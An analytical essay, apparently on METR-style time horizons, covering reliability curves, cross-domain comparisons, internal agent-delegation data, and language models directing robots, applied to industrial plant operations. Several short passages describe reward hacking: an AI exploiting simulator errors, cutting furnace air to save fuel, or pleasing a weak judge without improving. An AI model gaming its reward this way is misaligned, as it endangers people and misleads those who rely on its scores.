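METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average β on the original suite at roughly 0.6. Each halving of task length then divides the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. For 99% reliability, the odds of failure have to fall from 1:1 to 1:99. That takes 7.7 halvings, which makes the 99% horizon about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. This fraction depends heavily on β. It is about 1/580 if β is 0.5 and 1/54 if β is 0.8.

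Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, however far it has already come. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h), so t_p = h · ln(p)/ln(0.5)

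One rationale is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. On this reasoning, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. If this is right, agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes, which would be a serious weakness in a plant.

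The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly the level of the best recent models on software.

| Required success rate | Logistic curve, β = 0.6 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 hours | 13 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours 10 minutes | 6 hours |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 49 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

The formulas agree at 50% by construction and diverge on short tasks. Halving the length of a short task halves its risk of failure under a constant hazard, but divides that risk by only 1.8 under the logistic curve with this β. The difference compounds to a factor of three over the six or seven halvings between 50% and 99% reliability.

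The true figure could be lower than either. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which generalizes Ord's by letting the hazard rise or fall as the task goes on. The hazard appeared to fall for every model. The Weibull curve fitted better for 7 of the 14 language models and the logistic curve for the other 7, so the data do not clearly favor either. But the two curves give very different estimates at high success rates, and Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell them apart there. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this analysis and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. He notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic figure. For the agent in the table, that would mean about 36 seconds instead of 12 minutes.

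However, a hazard curve that falls across tasks does not show that the hazard falls within each task. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but some tasks have a higher hazard than others. The agent fails the long, high-hazard tasks, so most of its successes on long tasks come from the low-hazard ones, and the average hazard appears to decline. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no logistic or Weibull horizon curve can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

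Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task. In METR's original suite, Zhao found that the five strongest models succeeded on both runs more often than this, which is evidence against a falling hazard if several untestable assumptions hold. In the revised suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The pattern could also mean that human time measures difficulty only loosely, and that agents nearly always succeed at some tasks and nearly always fail at others.

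If the second explanation is right, a plant could find the jobs an agent does reliably and assign it only those. An average 99% horizon would then be too pessimistic. But the plant would have to test each kind of job many times, because eight successes in eight runs, about the number METR uses, show only that the failure rate is probably below 31%.

The averaging matters for 80% horizons too. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates the chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from the success rate across all tasks of that length. The two definitions give 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about ten. A plant can't choose which problems come up, so it usually needs the second definition, which gives the shorter horizon.

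METR does not report 99% horizons, for practical reasons. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and makes it hard to measure how long people take on them. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and the rule of three gives the same number for a 1% failure rate. The share of tasks that are broken or wrongly scored would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score at most 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

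Even the 80% figures are uncertain. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them flatten the whole curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes.

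None of this necessarily changes the rate of progress. If the curve keeps its shape from one model to the next, requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% divides every horizon by the same number and doesn't change the doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon 200 times shorter means a delay of about 28 months. METR finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher levels, and Hamilton found no sign that the shape changes with model size. These findings reasonably support treating the effect of the reliability requirement as part of the constant k, but nobody has checked this at 99%.

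### Ways around sparse feedback

Simulators restore the resets and inexpensive attempts that physical operations lack. An AI can face ten thousand pump failures in a day, and a program can score every response. Hogarth and colleagues report that simulation also helps people, who judge probabilities quite accurately after experiencing simulated outcomes, even on problems they typically get wrong. But 3,000 trials without a failure in a simulator bound the failure rate only in that simulator. A rare real trip may come from something the simulator's builders left out, such as a blocked sensor line or a valve wired backwards. Training can make this worse, because an AI that searches hard for high scores will tend to exploit the simulator's errors.

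Plants could instead score decisions on signals that arrive constantly, such as temperature or fuel use. If small temperature excursions happen 100 times a year and a better policy halves them, the same test takes about half a plant-year per policy instead of 47. But this works only if the signal tracks the outcome that matters. A furnace uses less fuel with less excess air, but with too little air the fuel burns incompletely and the furnace becomes dangerous. An AI rewarded for saving fuel would cut the air toward that point. Engineers can set limits for the hazards they know about, but to confirm that fewer excursions mean fewer trips, they would still need the long record of trips that these signals were meant to replace.

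Many plants have decades of logs. According to Kahneman and Klein, an algorithm needs, among other things, the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Predicting delivery times or the wear on a common type of pump may meet these requirements, but rare emergencies usually don't. The logs also cover only the actions operators chose. If operators always cut the feed at the first warning, the logs don't show what happens when they wait. An operator may also have acted on a smell or a noise that no sensor recorded, so situations that look identical in the data may have been different for the operator.

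Human review before action can prevent harm even if the AI learns nothing. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer independently catches nine errors in ten, the combined failure rate is 0.1%. The reviewer's corrections also provide quick feedback for training. But the 0.1% figure assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the AI's, which may not hold. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence of automation bias, in which operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. A reviewer who has never seen a particular emergency may also find the AI's wrong answer plausible, or reject a good answer because it is unfamiliar.

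Review also takes time, and some upsets leave only seconds for it. The work of reviewing doesn't fall in proportion to the AI's errors. METR notes that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out.

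## Time horizons compared across domains

In July 2025 METR compared time horizons across several domains, including one physical domain, driving. Its numbers are now out of date, but the study is still the main evidence on whether the software trend is unusual. It did not settle whether domains that start far behind software catch up, though newer results on computer use give a partial answer.

### Horizons from published scores

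METR relied almost entirely on existing data. It chose nine benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. They cover areas such as programming, mathematics contests, graduate-level science questions, videos, and the use of websites and desktop software.

METR's usual method requires the result of every attempt at every task, but most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. Where scores were available for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed β was 0.6, the average in its own suite, and found the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose a benchmark contains only ten-minute tasks and a model completes 77% of them. The logit of 0.77 is 1.2, and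 dividing by 0.6 gives 2, so the horizon is two doublings above ten minutes, or 40 minutes.

On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method. It can be very inaccurate when a model's horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks. An error in the assumed slope, β, also distorts the estimated growth rate. If the true β is 1.2 instead of 0.6, the same rise in scores represents half as many doublings, so the doubling time is twice as long.

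METR considered the time-horizon method unsuitable for a benchmark if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%. Video length was a poor guide to the difficulty of questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly when the video was under two minutes long and 67.4% when it lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add many steps, because the answer depends on a few moments. Some plant work may be similar, since watching a stable unit for eight hours is not obviously harder than watching it for one.

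Price was no better as a guide to which tasks AI could do. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with what the jobs paid. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises the broader possibility that different kinds of difficulty, such as those of digging a canal and discovering a law of physics, may have no common unit of time.

### The results in 2025

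The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite fell in the middle of this group, so its trend was not peculiar to its tasks. In visual computer use, where a model looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's driving system doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

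Many of the human times behind these figures are rough. For one mathematics benchmark, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, he assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, from memories of practicing for job interviews. Nguyen and Fithian note that even in METR's current software suite, an expert set the time for 29% of the tasks because timed attempts were missing or invalid. As in software, an error shared by all the times in a benchmark would not change the doubling time.

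The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem for applying these results to plant operations. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and METR expects them to be easier than real work in the same domain. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. If so, the study would have missed the slow domains, and its finding of exponential growth in every domain it examined would be weaker evidence of a general trend. METR doesn't know whether real tasks differ from benchmarks by a constant factor or in their rate of improvement. The benchmark rate could carry over to real tasks only if the difference is a constant factor.

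### Why driving needed another measure

Driving has no set of separate tasks that a model passes or fails. What people record is how far the car goes before the driver has to take over, which is a form of intervention rate. METR therefore started from M, the mean time between takeovers. If a takeover is equally likely at every moment, the same constant hazard that Ord first assumed for software agents, the horizon is the half-life:

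h = M · ln 2

If drivers take over once every two hours on average, the horizon is 120 × 0.69, or about 83 minutes. That was a good result for a programming agent in 2025, but a car with the same horizon still needs a person ready at the wheel.

The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two tracking apps. METR converted miles into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and weighted the two equally. The resulting doubling time was about 20 months, which is about three times software's doubling time since 2019 and nearly five times its doubling time since 2023.

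The Tesla estimate is not very stable. *Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary version of the study, reported a sixfold improvement in three years, or a doubling about every 14 months. It also put Tesla's horizon at roughly the same level as software's, even though driving improved much more slowly. Computer use was far below software but improved about as fast. A domain's level in one year is therefore a poor guide to how fast it improves.

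Tesla's rate doesn't represent all driving, let alone all physical work. METR thought that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead, but Waymo did not publish the takeover data that the method needs. One claim put Waymo at 17,000 miles between takeovers, which at 30 miles per hour would be a horizon of nearly 400 hours. The preliminary version mentions this claim but treats it as unreliable because nobody defined a takeover. Tesla drivers may also use the system only where they expect it to work well. If they try it on harder roads as it improves, the takeover data will understate its progress.

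Driving is also low-level control, while most of the work in a refinery control room or a dispatch office is making supervisory decisions. The Tesla figure shows that a physical skill can improve exponentially and still fall steadily further behind software, but it is not an estimate of how fast AI will get better at running a refinery.

### Whether computer use caught up

METR could not say whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate, because computer use was the only such domain in its data. Its main computer-use benchmark was OSWorld, which has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications. When OSWorld appeared in April 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%.

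Scores then rose quickly. Epoch AI put the best systems at a little over 40% in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4% that September, according to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 pushes coding SOTA, but its physics intuition still lags* (Buntz, 2025). Future Humanism (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 passed the human baseline in March 2026, scoring 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%.

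OSWorld tasks take people only about two minutes each, so a model can beat people on them and still fail at an afternoon's office work. *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the company's guide, match receipts against bank records, find the employee's details in an old report, respond to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and the agent must pass all of them to complete it. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on the earlier benchmark, completed 20.6% of the new tasks.

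OSWorld 2.0 also reports how success varies with task length. The table gives the results for two other leading models of the time.

| Human time | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

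Neither model comes near a 50% success rate even in the group with the shortest tasks, so their horizons must be well under 45 minutes. Success rates hardly change for tasks up to about two hours long and then drop, but each group is so small that a single task shifts its rate by four to six percentage points.

METR notes that two benchmarks in the same domain allow a rough estimate of the slope, which it did not have for computer use. Opus 4.8's two scores have logits of 1.62 and −1.35. If every task had its benchmark's median length (2 minutes and 96 minutes), the model's horizon h in minutes would satisfy both of these:

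h = 2 · 2^(1.62/β) and h = 96 · 2^(−1.35/β)

Solving gives a β of about 0.53, close to METR's assumed 0.6, and a horizon of about 17 minutes. The horizon estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because the tasks vary widely in length, the human times for OSWorld 2.0 come from ranges that two annotators chose, and the two benchmarks differ in more than length.

METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series. If Opus 4.8 was at least as good, its software horizon was at least 40 times its computer-use horizon. In 2025, METR found a gap of 40 to 100 times. Assuming the same slope, the best single-model score on the original OSWorld corresponds to a horizon of about 9 seconds in April 2024 and 21 minutes in August 2026. The horizon therefore doubled about seven times in 28 months, or once every four months, which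 is close to the pace for software over the same period.

Time horizons for computer use seem to have grown about as fast as those for software while remaining shorter, as expected if the rate of progress transfers between domains. A constant delay fits the data equally well. If computer use is always two years behind and software time horizons double every 131 days, software horizons should be about 48 times as long. Only a wider gap after software's recent speed-up would favor a constant delay.

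More recent scores are inconclusive. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% of tasks fully completed, twice the figure for Opus 4.8. At face value, this implies a horizon of about an hour, still roughly 40 times shorter than a software horizon of a working week. But Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run, which may have made the test easier. Claude Opus 5 earned 75.4% of the available partial credit in Anthropic's version, according to the software company Vellum, and 70.2% on a subset of the tasks with official settings, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% on that subset. Partial credit makes agents look much closer to finishing the work than they are. For example, Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of it but completed only a fifth of the tasks.

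Agents also now fail for different reasons. In the original OSWorld study, more than 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 operate the screen well, but they forget constraints, miss information that arrives mid-task, and guess when they should ask. They spend less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. A control-room AI with these habits would be dangerous, because the state of a plant changes while the operator is working and some of it never appears on the screen.

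Computer use offers encouraging evidence that the rate of improvement carries over between domains. Models started with poor perception and very short time horizons, yet their progress kept pace with software for two years. However, models can practice computer use almost as easily as programming, because many copies of OSWorld can run in parallel and a full evaluation takes under an hour. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to improve at it. Neither condition holds for refinery emergencies, so the result is much weaker evidence about domains with sparse feedback.

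### Physical tasks

No published study appears to have measured a time horizon, or a trend in one, for running plants or moving goods. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still takes its comparison between domains from METR's 2025 study. The paper attributes agents' results in software partly to four favorable conditions and argues that all four are weaker for physical robots.

METR's study collected scores for RLBench, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. It used 18 tasks and assumed that a person would take as long on each one as its recorded demonstration lasted. The study's stated conclusions don't draw on RLBench, and METR listed task-level RLBench data among the things it still wanted.

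The closest thing to a measured time horizon for a real physical task is an anecdote. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, philh followed Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions for making coffee in a London apartment and sent it photos along the way. Claude mistook a saucepan for a kettle and a blue thermos mug for a black French press. It never found the kettle because it worked with what was already in the photos and didn't ask to see the whole kitchen.

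A commenter under the post counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without help, and guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. That is one failure every 2.3 minutes of human work. The formula METR used for driving then gives a horizon of 1.6 minutes (2.3 × ln 2), with a 95% interval of 33 seconds to 8 minutes. METR's figure of about two minutes for the same model probably comes from this estimate.

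Other readers repeated the experiment with newer models. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes, and GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with one minor lapse. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, both newer than Gemini 3 Pro, failed badly. One of them picked the wrong button as the power switch, then suggested reporting the espresso machine as broken. These results are hard to compare because every reader had a different kitchen and some readers were more helpful than others. If the same pattern held in a single kitchen, it would count against a tight link between software ability and physical guidance, and would suggest that vision matters more.

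The 1.6-minute figure also compares Claude, which had only text and occasional photos, with a person in the room who can see and handle things directly. People find remote guidance hard too. One commenter, who supports industrial automation equipment by voice and video, once asked a customer to check that the cables on an enclosure were properly connected. It took 20 minutes to discover that the network cable was missing. A fair horizon for this kind of work would need times from people who give directions using only text and occasional photos, and nobody in the discussion had collected any.

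## Digital work outside the benchmarks

An AI may fail to guide someone through making coffee because it misreads the photos, because the request is vague or because the kitchen is unfamiliar. Everyday research and programming tasks help separate these causes. They involve no friction, sensors or grippers, but their instructions are often incomplete and there is usually no program to score the result. If agents do as well on these tasks as on benchmarks, their problems in plants must come mainly from the physical world. If they do much worse, even perfect sensors and robots would not fully close the gap between software benchmarks and plants.

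### When people judge the result

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR tested how scoring alone affects measured performance. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, whose maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent never saw the maintainers' own tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and found none that a maintainer could accept without substantial extra work.

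Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original task took. So the agent had done much of the work, even though a strict reviewer would give it zero. Such flaws matter less in software, where someone can repair the code before using it, than in a plant, where a slightly wrong set-point takes effect at once unless somebody checks it first.

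Zero successes in 15 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%. Under METR's logistic formula with a β of 0.6, a drop in success rate from 38% to 18% corresponds to a horizon 3.3 times shorter. Changing the grading therefore seems to have cut the horizon at least threefold, although the sample is tiny and both projects have unusually high standards. METR thought agents might be improving at documentation and code quality about as fast as at core programming, but from a lower starting point, which results from one model at one date can't test.

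Kinniment and colleagues went further in November 2026 by including tasks where even the goal requires judgment. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, models in one task designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar." METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, so a design could presumably clear the bar without being useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used similar tests in its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which included a benchmark of conceptual argumentation and a task called Sunlight, in which the agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report.

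It is hard to say how fast models are improving at such tasks. They made real progress in a year, moving from clearly below the bar to borderline above it, but the grades have no unit, so nobody can compare that progress with the seven- to tenfold yearly growth in software time horizons that recent doubling times imply. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

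In 2025 METR identified one way the gap might close, which is to use language models as judges when training models on tasks that no program can score. The test on philosophical arguments is discouraging for this idea, because the models judging the arguments did worse than people. A model trained to satisfy a poor judge could get better scores without getting better at the work.

### Tasks delegated inside OpenAI

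OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a much larger body of real work, the tasks the company's researchers hand to coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes its November figures. In October, agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. *Research acceleration* also reports that OpenAI's models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

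OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title as the November one, explains how the company measured success up to July. The November figures presumably use a similar method. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Human time was an estimate of how long a person would take, whereas METR times people doing the same tasks.

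That last choice probably leaves the tasks that are easier to check. Fixing a crashed training run has a clear outcome, but proposing a research direction may not have one for months. The classifier may also accept work that a careful reviewer would reject, as the automatic tests did in METR's 2025 study. Both problems would make the agents look better at real work as a whole than they are.

The requirement that nobody step in has the opposite effect. OpenAI's September report says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. Some interventions rescue a failing agent, but others may only supply a detail that the researcher forgot to mention. METR specifies its tasks precisely enough that an agent shouldn't need the second kind of help. OpenAI could say in September that it had built an "automated research intern,"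 able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, because the intern works under human direction. Agents working alone still fail most tasks of four to eight hours.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), writing for the technology site TechRadar, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Checking a training run for signs of trouble is perhaps the closest task in this data to monitoring an industrial plant, so the agents' success at it is encouraging. But a training run produces complete digital logs, and engineers can usually restart it from a saved copy.

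These differences make the overall trend hard to interpret, because researchers changed what they delegated. If run checks' share of all tasks rose by 20 percentage points and inference coding's share fell by the same amount, overall success would rise by about 11 points (0.2 × 54) without any improvement in the agents. That is nearly half of the reported gain on two-to-four-hour tasks. The trend could also understate improvement, since people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust an agent.

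METR's formula can turn OpenAI's percentages into rough horizons. The middle of the two-to-four-hour range on a logarithmic scale is 2.8 hours, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is exactly one doubling higher. The slope is therefore the difference between the two logits. For October this gives

β = logit(0.46) − logit(0.35) = −0.16 + 0.62 = 0.46

h = 2.8 · 2^(−0.16/0.46) ≈ 2.2 hours

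The same calculation for March gives a steeper slope of 0.69 and a horizon of 51 minutes.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

METR's horizon for the best recent models is about 40 hours, about 18 times as long as the October figure. The 80% horizons are much less certain than the 50% horizons because they come from extending the line to tasks far shorter than the two-hour ones at the edge of the data.

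### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

The writer Ramez Naam thinks data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the benchmark trend is badly misleading about both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons inside the two companies with the horizons that benchmarks imply. The Google data come from its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam calculates the benchmark horizons by converting the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number, to a METR-style horizon.

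When Naam matches each company's model with its own ECI score, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizon in AI 2027, an influential scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence, is 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's. The best ECI-based horizon on September 1, which Naam puts at 26.7 hours, is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The last two ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes implied by the two success rates for October.

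The ratios of 133 and 177 combine the gap between benchmarks and real work with any lead that another company's model has, because they compare agents inside OpenAI and Google with the best model anywhere. METR's results also suggest that 26.7 hours is too long. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of one working week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours. Dividing that by 12 minutes gives a ratio of 33 to 50. Naam's model-matched ratio of 33 is therefore at the low end of a range calculated without ECI, which largely answers an objection he discusses in his post, that ECI might be a poor measure.

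The human times behind the ratio of 33 still may not be comparable. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates may describe researchers who already know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that outsiders took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to fix the same problems. If that range applies here, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would take METR's newcomers one to four hours, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Timing METR-style newcomers on a sample of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate would settle this, but nobody has published such a comparison.

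Very short horizons are also hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks in METR's suite are almost equally difficult for AI. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a slight change in success on short tasks could move the 80% horizon from 10 minutes to 30, and a 33-fold gap in time would mean a smaller gap in difficulty than it suggests.

Naam also addresses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. Researchers ask for things that can't be done, give contradictory instructions or lose access to the data they need. If a fifth of all tasks were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Removing them would raise October's success rates to 57.5% and about 44%. The implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44 for October, but only from 13 minutes to 19 for March. Impossible tasks could therefore make the measured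 80% horizon too short and hide most of its growth. People would fail the impossible tasks too, so the best remedy would be to measure how often they succeed at the same set of tasks.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Cotra (2026) makes a relevant argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, written two weeks before Naam's post. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI assistance. Cotra reasons that, because computing power also drives progress, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, perhaps around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. It would be surprising if agents that are reliable only on 12-minute tasks could produce that speedup, unless people get most of the benefit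 from longer tasks on which they keep correcting the agent.

However, METR's figure of 1.9 comes from benchmark performance on clearly defined tasks, the kind of evidence Naam disputes. Anthropic's most relevant figure on real work is that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings. The increase is large, but it can't be converted into a time horizon. Neither METR nor the AI 2027 forecasters appear to have published a reply to Naam.

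### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for physical operations. Naam bases it on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If the gap is widening, the delay would keep growing instead of staying fixed.

OpenAI's success rates imply different growth rates depending on the required reliability. The implied 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, or one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.3, which would be one doubling every 19 months. The two rates differ because the fitted slope fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Agents got much better at long tasks, while the extrapolated success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes hardly changed.

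That flattening may not be real. If the slope was 0.6 in both months, the two-to-four-hour tasks imply a doubling every 4.0 months and the four-to-eight-hour tasks one every 3.3 months, at every level of reliability. Both are close to the recent software doubling time of 3.6 months. Telling the two slopes apart with 95% confidence would take about 1,600 independent sessions behind each of the four percentages. OpenAI left points with fewer than 50 sessions out of its September charts, but a large research organization could easily have many more than 50. Even with enough sessions, a shift toward more varied work could flatten the curve without any change in the agents, because mixing easy and hard kinds of task makes length a weaker predictor of success.

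At 50% reliability, the ratio between the horizons on METR's suite and those implied inside OpenAI looks roughly constant. In early March, the best model on METR's suite had a horizon of about 12 hours, 14 times the implied horizon inside OpenAI. By October the ratio was about 18, but METR's horizons are too uncertain to distinguish 18 from 14. The comparison covers only seven months, and the agents' apparent progress may partly reflect researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

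Progress may be slower on work that is harder to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. It warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that has not been a focus of such training, but only about a year of earlier data was available for comparison. If the speed-up is limited to checkable tasks, the gap between them and tasks that need judgment has been growing since it began. METR's two grades for evaluation design cannot confirm or rule this out.

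The evidence therefore moderately favors a constant factor for delegated work with a clear outcome, at 50% reliability. It doesn't settle whether the rate is the same at 80%, and there is very little evidence about judgment. This suggests that an AI supervisor's horizon in a plant could be 15 to 20 times shorter than the horizon on the software benchmark, before accounting for poor sensors or dangerous equipment. Correcting for newcomers' times would not remove this part of the gap, because an AI in a control room would replace or assist experienced operators.

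## Experiments in which language models direct robots

Having language models control a robot tests more directly whether software ability carries over to physical work, because researchers can change the model but keep the same robot and tasks. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Their results depend heavily on what the model controls, which ranges from the order in which the robot does a few errands to the force on each joint.

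### Errands for a robot without arms

Robotics companies often have a language model decide what to do and a robot foundation model carry out the movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, tested only the decision-making, using a robot simple enough to need no robot foundation model. The robot was a TurtleBot 4, which resembles a robot vacuum with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The language model chose actions such as driving forward, going to a point on a map, taking a photo or messaging someone, and standard navigation software moved the wheels.

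The tasks are the stages of delivering butter to someone in an office, plus the whole delivery. Six models attempted each task five times. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the building also attempted the tasks, steering the robot remotely with the same tools the models used.

| Task | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the entrance | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which one contains the butter | 43% | 100% |
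| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 10% | 67% |
| Cross the building in stages of at most 4 meters | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 27% | 100% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. People averaged 95%. Each model had only 30 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's score is about 25% to 58%. That is too wide to rank the leading models reliably, but they clearly scored lower than people.

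Many of the failures had nothing to do with moving the robot. Grok 4 told the recipient that the butter had arrived, then six seconds later sent the robot back to its charger. In the task with the 4-meter limit, models kept choosing points in a straight line toward the target, regardless of walls. Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of its five attempts, but the researchers attributed this to luck, because failed moves happened to let the robot drift around a corner until the kitchen was in range.

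Training for embodied reasoning (reasoning about physical space and robots) did not seem to help. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which has this training, scored 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the difference was four successes in 30, and ER 1.5 may be based on a smaller model than Pro, since it responds about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training could have improved that smaller model without bringing it up to Pro's level.

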